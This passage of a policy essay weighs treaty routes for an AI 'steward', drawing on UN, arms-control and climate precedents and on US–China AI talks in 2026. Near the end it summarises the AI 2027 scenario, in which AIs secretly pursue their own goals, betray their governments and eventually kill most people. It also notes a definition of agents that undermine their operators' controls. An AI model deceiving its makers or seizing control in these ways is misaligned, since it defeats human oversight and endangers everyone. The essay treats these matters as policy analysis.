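With the first clause, the charter might well be in force a few years later. The new organisation would have a council, a budget and a headquarters, and 60 governments would be legally bound to carry out the steward's decisions, but there might be no steward. If only American and Chinese companies could build one, the organisation would need permission from a non-party to use their work. Governments have already shown that they can refuse. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both (Miotti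 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). The members could try to train their own system, but they would start behind and have far fewer chips.

Under the second clause, the charter does not bind the 60 governments until both leading states ratify. If China and 80 others joined but the US Senate refused, the charter would remain out of force, like the test-ban treaty. The last state to hold out could also demand concessions in return for ratifying. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the emissions condition could not be met without Russia, and Russia secured the European Union's support for its entry to the World Trade Organization before it ratified in 2004. A leading state in that position might demand control over the steward's specification.

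The second clause still looks better for a charter. A court with 60 members can usefully try people from those 60 countries, but a steward that cannot reach the leading states is much less useful. Its members would also have promised to obey an organisation whose equipment other governments could cut off. A list of two names is also much less fragile than a list of 44.

The drafters might combine the clauses, so that sixty ratifications would start a preparatory office but the steward's powers would begin only when both leading states had joined. The office would write safety tests, train inspectors and settle how states would shut the steward down. The test-ban commission works roughly this way, though its founders expected the arrangement to be temporary.

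The treaty could instead follow the Kyoto Protocol and enter into force only once states that together hold, say, 85 per cent of the world's AI computing power have ratified it. This threshold would adjust automatically if a third country caught up. It would also require a count of each state's chips, which some governments would rather keep secret, and it would give a veto to any state with more than 15 per cent without naming it.

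### Can a treaty change the states outside it?

The best-known case for making treaties without the most powerful states is political scientist Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which examines the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court. Bower argues that a treaty can influence states that haven't joined it. If the treaty is widely supported, it can change the standards by which governments judge one another, and states outside it then come under pressure to act more like its members.

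Landmines are his stronger case. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and by the mid-2010s only about a dozen did. The United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama restricted their use to the defence of South Korea. China stopped exporting them. These changes were not all due to the treaty, because Congress had already banned American exports in 1992, and an army that fights mostly abroad needs mines less than one defending a long border.

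That difference became important after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines in very large numbers. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not let a party leave during a war. About 160 states remain in the treaty. The ban seems to have influenced states outside it when they had little use for mines, but it lost members once a dangerous neighbour ignored it.

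The ICC also had some influence over non-members for a time. Governments that rejected the court's authority over their own people were willing to use it against others. In 2005 the United States and China abstained, which let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 both voted to refer the situation in Libya. In 2023 President Biden ordered US agencies to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine with the court.

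After the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, the United States went from staying outside the court to trying to break it. Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025. By December they covered 11 judges and prosecutors, some of whom said that they and their families had been "wiped out economically and socially", according to Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'*. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would press member states to leave.

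On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports that the measures cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar, and give US firms six months to end their business with it. Rubio presented the delay as a chance for member states to negotiate, according to CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"*. Eight American allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, objected in a joint statement. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, has discussed what its foreign minister called the "nuclear option" of using an EU law that forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions.

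Seven of the court's 125 members are now withdrawing, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave*. American pressure explains only some of these departures:

- Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced theirs in September 2025, ten months before Rubio's campaign, and called the court a tool of neocolonial repression. They gave formal notice in June 2026, as the Zambian Observer reports.
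- Chad said that a US official had asked it in July 2026 to reconsider its membership, according to Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Venezuela and Nauru have also announced their departure since the campaign began.
- Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November 2026, after the court had criticised it for not arresting Vladimir Putin during a visit.

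Hungary, by contrast, stayed in the International Criminal Court. It had been due to leave on 2 June 2026, but a new government under Péter Magyar cancelled the withdrawal in May, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*. The court's money and software are in more danger than its membership. So far it has kept about 94 per cent of its members through an open attempt to dismantle it, which is better than its critics might have expected.

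A steward would be easier to disable than a court. Judges can hear a case with paper files and a bank account in euros, but a superintelligence needs large numbers of advanced chips, along with spare parts and software from the firms that made them. A similar order from the US Treasury could cut off the supply of all three.

The larger difficulty with applying Bower's argument is that the landmine campaign asked the great powers to refrain from something. A government can stop using a weapon out of embarrassment, or because its allies complain, without joining the treaty. A steward needs the leading states to hand over computing power, admit inspectors and obey orders they dislike, and embarrassment is unlikely to make them do so.

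Stigma would work better against rule by an AI that nobody had authorised. A hundred states could go further than a UN declaration and forbid it by treaty. Even if the leading states stayed outside the treaty, they might find such a system more awkward to deploy. This would be a real gain from the treaty route, although it would not create a good steward.

The best argument for letting middle-sized states start alone is that they control some of the supplies needed for advanced AI chips. Miotti notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines they require. A treaty that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could threaten to withhold equipment from states that refused to join. Withholding it would slow the building of new computing power but leave existing chips running.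 The United States could also retaliate, and the Netherlands is already weighing how far to defend the ICC against it. Taiwan depends on American arms and could hardly join a coalition against the United States.

### Treaties already made or proposed for AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the nearest thing to a standalone treaty on AI. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, one of eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, signed on the first day. China took no part. The convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, but it had not entered into force by the end of 2025.

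Parties to the convention promise that their use of AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though they may exclude national security. A conference of the parties discusses progress but cannot give orders. Each party decides how to apply the principles to private companies, a looser treatment that American negotiators had pressed for. The United States signed the resulting text, which demands little of the firms most likely to build a superintelligence.

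In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a Pacific summit that autumn. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal, with no founding treaty in force. China says the organisation would coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, and has not suggested that an AI should govern anyone. If China turns the plan into a treaty, it will probably choose the venue and have the largest say over the text. A steward's charter negotiated there might start with only one of the two leading states as a member.

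The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has gone furthest in designing an AI agency, though its agency would stop states from building a superintelligence rather than give one authority. Its researchers published two quite different versions in 2025. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the institute's leaders. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every party has one vote at an annual conference. A 15-member executive council would consist of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. No member would have a veto, so a majority of the council could order an inspection of an American laboratory over American objections.

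In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed replacing that council with one that would at first include only the United States and China (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The new council would decide by consensus, and either country could also veto the technical staff's decisions.

| Question | Treaty published with the book | Agreement of November 2025 |
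|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | 15 states, ten of them elected | The United States and China at first |
| Who can order a surprise inspection? | A majority of the council | Both leading states together |
| Who can amend the text? | The parties, if none objects | The council alone |
| Who pays? | All parties, on a scale based on UN dues | Members of the council |

Scher and colleagues explain the change by arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading states, and that a text is easier to revise when fewer governments have to approve it. Both points are fair. But Brazil could join the November agreement and later be bound by amendments that Washington and Beijing made without it. To leave, it would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips. The inspection rule also lets each leading state block surprise visits to its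 own laboratories, so the two would have to rely on their intelligence services to detect each other's violations.

Both drafts put heavy pressure on states that don't join. Only parties could own large clusters of AI chips, and any party could, as a last resort, use sabotage or even military force against a non-party that was trying to build a superintelligence. The drafts base such action on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and many governments would dispute that a training run counts as one. The pressure would also come mainly from the two leading states, so it would be of little use to a coalition without them.

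The book's treaty does not set any condition for entry into force, a gap that a steward's charter should avoid. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a clause takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has consented. If 150 governments attended the conference, any one of them could hold up the ban.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the ban, including years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. States could negotiate a steward's charter during the ban, when inspectors would already be in place and there would be no finished superintelligence to bargain over. They acknowledge that the political will for the ban does not exist.

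### A treaty by invitation

The Board of Peace shows how a leading state can use a separate treaty for its own purposes. In November 2025, the Security Council endorsed a body of that name to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza. But the charter that Trump and representatives of about twenty governments signed in Davos on 22 January 2026 gives the board a wider mandate and does not mention Gaza. Ponzio observes that some governments see the board as an alternative to the UN.

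The charter needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. It names Trump as chairman, lets him choose which governments to invite and who will succeed him, and makes the board's decisions subject to his approval. Ordinary members serve for three years unless they contribute more than a billion dollars in the first year.

Treaty law would not prevent a government with a superintelligence from writing a steward's charter along the same lines. It could name itself keeper of the specification, invite friendly governments and declare the treaty in force within weeks. Other governments could still refuse to join. France had already declined its invitation before the Davos signing, and neither China nor the United Kingdom signed there.

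## A bargain between the United States and China first

The United States and China could settle the steward's main terms between themselves before any other government negotiates. Their bargain could take one of three forms.

| Form | Whom it binds | What other states can do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Nobody in law | Welcome it, copy it or ignore it | US–China climate announcement, 2014 |
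| Bilateral treaty | The two governments | Join later, if the text allows | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |
| Identical drafts put to a wider conference | Nobody until states ratify the result | Ask for changes before adoption | Non-proliferation drafts, 1967 |

Any of these would be harder to write for a steward than for a limit on weapons, because the two governments would be sharing control of one system. They would have to agree on its specification, where to put its hardware and who can stop it. A shutdown rule is hard to design with only two parties. If shutdown takes both governments, either can keep the steward running against the other's wishes. If one government can order it alone, it might do so when the steward orders it to close a data centre. The two could let either government suspend the steward for a few weeks and require the consent of both to end its mandate. But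 a government that still thought the steward dangerous when the suspension expired would have no lawful way to keep it off.

### Three premises

The case for starting with two governments rests on three premises:

1. Only the governments that host frontier AI can deliver a steward.
2. Two governments can agree faster than 193.
3. Other states will accept what those two have agreed.

If all three are true, a conference that starts without a draft text could spend years negotiating terms that the leading states then refuse.

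The claim about delivery is mostly right, although The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Chinese models are slightly behind American ones. The larger problem is that neither government knows enough about what its companies are doing. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary, points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. In China, several ministries and agencies share oversight, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. A president who promised to hand over a superintelligence might not know whether a laboratory in his own country had kept a second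 one. The two governments also cannot guarantee the steward's hardware alone, since they depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch lithography machines.

The claim about speed is weaker, because delay often has causes other than the number of parties. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958 and argued for years about inspections on Soviet territory. In July 1963 they finished a treaty in under two weeks, after deciding to leave out underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor. The drafters of a steward's charter could not avoid inspections this way. Each leading state would want proof that the other had not kept a rival system, and agreeing on that proof would be just as hard for two governments as for 193.

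It is easier to judge whether other states will accept a text that the strongest states have already agreed on, because great powers have tried this several times.

### How the veto reached San Francisco

American, British and Soviet diplomats drafted the outline of the UN between August and October 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and refused to meet with China, so China joined the Americans and British for a short second round and had to accept most of what the other three had settled. The drafters agreed on a Security Council with permanent seats for the great powers. The Soviet Union insisted that a permanent member should be able to veto action in a dispute to which it was a party, and the drafters could not agree on this.

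Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the veto question at Yalta in February 1945. A permanent member that was party to a dispute would have to abstain from Security Council votes on resolving it peacefully, but could veto stronger measures, such as sanctions or force, even against itself. Stalin had earlier asked for a UN seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics, and at Yalta he also obtained separate seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia.

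The other governments officially learned of this formula from their invitations to San Francisco, where fifty states negotiated from April to June. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led an attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. His amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, after the great powers made clear that there would be no UN without the veto. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft to show the other delegates what voting against it would mean. The conference then approved the voting rule, with only Colombia and Cuba opposed and 15 states abstaining.

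The smaller states won changes on points that mattered less to the great powers. They made the Economic and Social Council a principal organ, widened the General Assembly's right to discuss world affairs, and won a promise of a review conference. Latin American governments secured a self-defence clause that protected their regional pact.

The prior bargain also left unclear how far the veto reached. In late May the Soviet delegation claimed that the veto covered even a decision to discuss a dispute, which the other great powers denied. The conference stalled until President Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, persuaded Stalin in Moscow to give way. If Washington and Beijing agreed that each could veto "orders affecting its vital interests", they might find at the wider conference that they had meant different things by that phrase.

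The ultimatum worked in 1945 because most governments preferred a UN with a veto to no UN. Many of today's governments might well prefer no steward. But the leading states would have a stronger threat than Connally had, because a steward could operate without the smaller states' membership, while the UN could hardly have been a world organization without them. If Washington and Beijing were ready to switch the steward on regardless, other governments could only choose between having a small say in it and having none.

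### Identical drafts in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1965. Their main disagreement was over an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. The United States dropped the plan, and on 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical texts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they still disagreed about whether Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, could inspect its own members. They did not complete that article until January 1968.

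Because the two superpowers submitted the same text, no delegation could play one off against the other, and any amendment had to satisfy both. They therefore had a joint veto over the wording, although no rule of procedure gave them one. Other states still won substantial concessions. The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Mexico led the push for an article that obliges the parties to negotiate on it. Italy and others objected to a treaty of unlimited duration and secured the initial term of 25 years. Non-nuclear states also strengthened the promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

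The other states did not change the central term, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. France and China were among the five but did not join until 1992, because they saw the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to control other countries. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

A charter that followed this path might gain a very wide membership and still lack the most important states after the United States and China. The harm would depend on whether an absent state could build its own superintelligence. France did little damage from outside the treaty because it said it would behave as if it were a member. India, also outside it, tested a nuclear device in 1974. If an absent state took the equivalent step in AI, the steward would face a rival with no obligations to it.

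### One announcement that spread and one accord that did not

On 12 November 2014, after months of quiet talks, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China would stop the growth in its carbon dioxide emissions by around 2030 and raise the non-fossil share of its energy to about 20 per cent. Each government had chosen its own target, so neither had to accept a limit set by the other.

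The announcement had no legal force, but it helped the Paris Agreement. It made it harder for opponents of climate policy in each country to argue, as they long had, that the other would do nothing. It also eased an old dispute between rich and poor states by saying that countries' differing responsibilities would be applied "in light of different national circumstances". Negotiators put that phrase into the Paris text thirteen months later. Small island states then won the aim of trying to hold warming to 1.5 degrees, which neither large emitter had offered.

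The easy bargain had drawbacks. The Paris Agreement let each country set its own target, as the Beijing deal had, and the United States has since withdrawn from the agreement twice. The model also suits emissions better than a steward, because two countries can cut emissions separately and at different speeds but must agree on a single version of a shared machine.

A bargain among powerful states can fail to win over the rest, as happened at an earlier climate summit. On the last day of the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled an accord and gave it to the other delegations in the final hours. Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela and several others objected to its content and to how the five had made it. Because the conference worked by consensus, these objections meant it could only "take note" of the text. Delegates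 had one night to consider the accord, compared with over a year to absorb the Beijing announcement and bargain around it. Washington and Beijing would therefore do well to publish a draft charter long before the conference opens, and to avoid a forum that works by consensus.

The governments that agreed first kept the terms they cared about most: a veto in the UN Charter, their own nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the right to set their own emissions targets in the Paris Agreement. A draft by the United States and China would probably bar the steward from acting against either country without that country's permission, which would exempt the two countries most likely to build a dangerous AI.

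### The plan that went to the UN first

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority without first agreeing on the terms with the Soviet Union. The Soviets had agreed only to the forum, a UN Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented the American plan there on 14 June.

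- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. It would license and inspect the rest.
- States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system of control was working.

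Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action on it. The talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

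Moscow had reason to refuse a plan that would have required it to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time. It also expected to be outvoted in any authority run by majority, because most UN members then sided with Washington. Baruch had made refusal more likely by adding clauses on punishment and the veto. An earlier American report, drawn up under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had proposed the authority without them, and Acheson objected to the additions.

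Supporters of a prior bargain can fairly say that Baruch won ten votes but not the Soviet Union's, which he needed. In private, the two governments might have traded concessions on the veto for concessions on the order of the steps. However, Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and it is hard to see what Truman could have offered to stop it. Going to the UN first may have made the failure more public without causing it.

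The same imbalance exists in AI. The United States leads, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to remarks by Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, reported by VOA. Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it behind. If the steward were built from an American system while Chinese development was frozen, Beijing would see it much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan. A bargain would be more likely to succeed if engineers from both countries built the steward, or if the United States made a substantial concession at the start.

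### What the two governments have agreed in 2026

The name of the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" makes it sound more like a forum for such a bargain than it is. The Trump administration says "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say AI, so the talks cover present systems as well as any that might govern. Berkowitz reports that the White House claimed China had agreed to use the term. The following Monday, a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

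In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue but did not set one up. Bessent announced the dialogue on 20 September after meeting China's vice-premier for economic affairs, He Lifeng, in New York. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments confirmed a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent has suggested that later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

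Neither side has said which incidents it would report. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed by VOA, expects the likely trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. The United States took a small step in October, when three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines an "SI control incident". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, but not cases where a hacker has tricked the agent into misbehaving. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to deal with deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so the channel would need a wider definition.

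Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

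Xi had made a narrower promise to President Biden in Peru in November 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that promise in a statement, as Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* reported at the time. The two governments have widened the promise in two years, but so far they have recorded the wider version less firmly.

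On 20 November Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The remark was still a shift from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. McGuire had thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, a view that will prove too pessimistic if the guardrails become a written agreement.

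### Rivalry in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese firms could not legally buy this computing power at home, but they had been able to rent it in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

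A government can tighten controls to have something to trade away, so the rules do not prove that a bargain is impossible. But they make a shared steward harder to build, because it would need advanced chips that both governments could access. Trump also said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States. If he held to that, an American company could not supply a neutral site for the steward, and China would have to trust a machine in the United States or insist on a second one in China.

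The understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble "as long as you and I are in charge". Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The new Congress takes office that month, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls.

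The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit, to be held at a Trump family resort on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). In principle they could show a draft there to the other large economies, but the American hosts have planned a different agenda. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that they have cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks and built the agenda around deregulation, energy and technological innovation, including AI.

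### Human control and the place of the UN

Both governments say people must stay in charge of AI. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", which matches the aim Bessent had set for the talks. A steward that could give orders to governments would contradict that aim, though one limited to verifying compliance might fit it. Xi's wording might even allow a more powerful system if the humans in control included the Chinese leadership.

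Some of the people who would have to build a steward are also opposed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

The United States and China disagree about where global rules should come from. Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI, but also said China wants the UN to have the central role. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China might therefore treat a bilateral bargain as a first draft for the UN, while Trump might treat it as a way to avoid the UN. They could sign the same joint statement with these plans in mind, and the disagreement would come out only when somebody proposed a wider conference.

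Trump and Xi issued a joint declaration about the UN with Vladimir Putin on 19 November. As leaders of permanent members of the Security Council, they promised to reform the UN so that it can deal better with global challenges. They also called the consent of states a principle of fundamental importance and warned the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their powers. Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) prints all four points, and none of them concerns AI. Governments that object so strongly to a court of human judges are unlikely to want a steward with authority over states that have not accepted it, especially if that includes them.

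The declaration is weak even by the standards of joint statements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin told reporters nobody would be forced to comply with it. The meeting still unnerved smaller countries, which feared that the three leaders wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). If these countries react this way to a statement with almost no content, they would probably resist a finished charter for a superintelligence, whatever its merits. Whether they would eventually accept one is a separate question from how much say they should have in it.

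### Two versions of a deal

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an alliance of campaign groups formed in 2024, wants a treaty as ambitious as the one Baruch proposed, but with the United States and China negotiating first. Its director, the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi, has focused on persuading people close to Trump that the president should propose a treaty to Xi. The coalition calls this "The Deal of the Century". Other states would then join a constituent assembly modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. International agencies run by human officials would control the most dangerous AI.

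The coalition avoids the mistake of announcing a plan before the main rival has seen it, but it may not have solved the problems of substance. Its agencies would need inspectors inside American and Chinese laboratories, and an assembly that decided by majority could outvote either government, as the Soviet Union feared would happen to it in 1946. The American states at Philadelphia also had less to lose, because they already shared a congress and had just fought a war on the same side. Still, Trump's talk of joint guardrails makes the coalition's first step look less far-fetched than it did a year ago.

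*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is fiction meant as a serious forecast. It is one of the few detailed accounts of how a great-power bargain might put an AI in office. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese superintelligences arm their countries to the brink of war, then propose to jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, that would serve both nations and enforce a peace treaty. At public ceremonies, each country destroys its old hardware in stages and replaces it with tamper-evident machines that can run only Consensus-1.

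The two governments believe they have struck a fair deal. But neither AI shares its makers' goals, so the system the AIs design is a compromise between them, and the humans are not really a party to it. The system keeps the peace for a while and later kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, the Americans slow down and build an AI that is loyal to its makers. It negotiates a treaty with the Chinese AI, which is still disloyal and secretly betrays the Chinese government in return for resources in space. Neither AI trusts the other to make chips honestly, so they devise an interlocking design and production process that each can check. A world government eventually forms, nominally under the UN but controlled by the United States.

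The story identifies a risk that could not have arisen in the older precedents, though it proves nothing about what would happen and its AIs' goals were invented. Roosevelt and Stalin distrusted each other, but neither had reason to suspect that his own draft had been written to undermine him. If two governments let their AIs negotiate a charter, each would have to check its own system as well as the other side's, and both would have to finish before either destroyed the hardware it might need to back out.

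## How long each route takes

An agreement between states goes through four stages before it starts to operate. Convening runs from the first formal call for an agreement to the first meeting on its contents. Negotiation runs from that meeting until states adopt a text. Ratification runs from adoption until enough states have ratified the text to bring it into force. Set-up runs from entry into force until the new institution first does its main job. If there is no new institution, set-up ends when the parties first meet or agree on working rules.

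The table gives these intervals, in months, for ten agreements. The usual example of a fast one is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up all but underground nuclear tests. A 2023 UN agreement on protecting marine life in the high seas, the waters beyond any state's control, is at the slow end.

| Agreement | Convening | Negotiation | Adoption to entry into force | Set-up |
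|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1945 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Amendment enlarging the Security Council, 1963 | About 84, including negotiation | – | 20 | 4 |
| Amendment on review conferences, 1965 | About 4, including negotiation | – | 30 | None needed |
| Amendment enlarging the Economic and Social Council, 1971 | About 5, including negotiation | – | 21 | 3 at most |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 55 | 57, of which the last round took 10 days | 2 | None needed |
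| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 44 | 34 | 21 | 23 |
| Landmine ban (Ottawa), 1997 | 4 | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | 64 | 39 | 47 | 24 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 5 | 43 | 11 | 25 |
| High seas agreement, 2023 | 136 | 87 | 31 | 12, if the first conference meets on time |

Some of these figures depend on the start and end dates chosen. For the International Criminal Court, set-up ends in June 2004, when the court opened its first investigation (ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia). The judges had taken office in March 2003 (Lawyers Committee for Human Rights), and the first trial began in January 2009 (Amnesty International 2021). For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set-up ends with the first inspection agreement, Finland's, and for the Paris Agreement it ends with the rules on how countries report their emissions.

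### Where each route loses time

States have taken between 20 and 30 months to bring UN Charter amendments into force after the General Assembly adopted them. The Ottawa Convention took less time and the Rome Statute took much more, so ratification under Article 108 has not been unusually slow.

The last ratification needed for a Charter amendment can come from a permanent member or from the wider membership. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* lists the United States as ratifying the enlargement of the Security Council on 31 August 1965, the day it took effect. By then 93 members had ratified, when fewer than 80 would have been enough. The United States also completed the 1971 amendment, in September 1973, according to the United Nations. But all five permanent members had ratified the amendment on review conferences by October 1967, and the United Nations'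 dates show that it took another eight months to reach two thirds of the membership, with Botswana's ratification. Hardly anyone opposed that amendment, but many governments had no reason to hurry. An amendment today would need 129 ratifications.

Standalone treaties vary far more in how long they take. The landmine ban took two and a half years from Canada's invitation to the first meeting of its parties, while the high seas agreement will have taken about 22 years from the General Assembly's first working group. The landmine ban was quick because the governments that came had already agreed on the aim. According to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal website, 97 of them agreed in June 1997 to use the Austrian draft as the basis for talks, and 89 states adopted the treaty that September.

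Governments spent a decade discussing whether they needed a high-seas treaty at all. A working group dated from 2004, but a committee on the treaty's contents first met in 2016. The formal conference opened in 2018, and the pandemic then postponed one of its sessions by two years. Governments also disagreed over who should profit from the genes of deep-sea organisms. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* counts nearly two decades of talks, while Ackerson's *Governing the Unowned Ocean* counts just over five years of negotiation. Both counts are fair, but the longer one is the better guide for planning a steward's charter, because most governments have not begun to discuss whether an AI should hold public office, and they must have that discussion before any drafting.

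The high seas agreement moved at an ordinary pace after adoption. Morocco supplied the sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025, according to the American Society of International Law, and the agreement took effect 120 days later. The United Nations has scheduled the first conference of the parties for January 2027.

A bargain among a few powers can be much quicker once their leaders want one. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. They opened talks on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the treaty took effect on 10 October, four months after Kennedy's announcement. Only the three original parties had to ratify it, and they didn't need to set up an inspectorate because each could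 detect tests above ground with its own instruments.

Those four months came at the end of a process that took nine and a half years, counting from April 1954, when India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The three powers had been negotiating on and off since October 1958. The treaty also left out France, which tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which did so until 1980.

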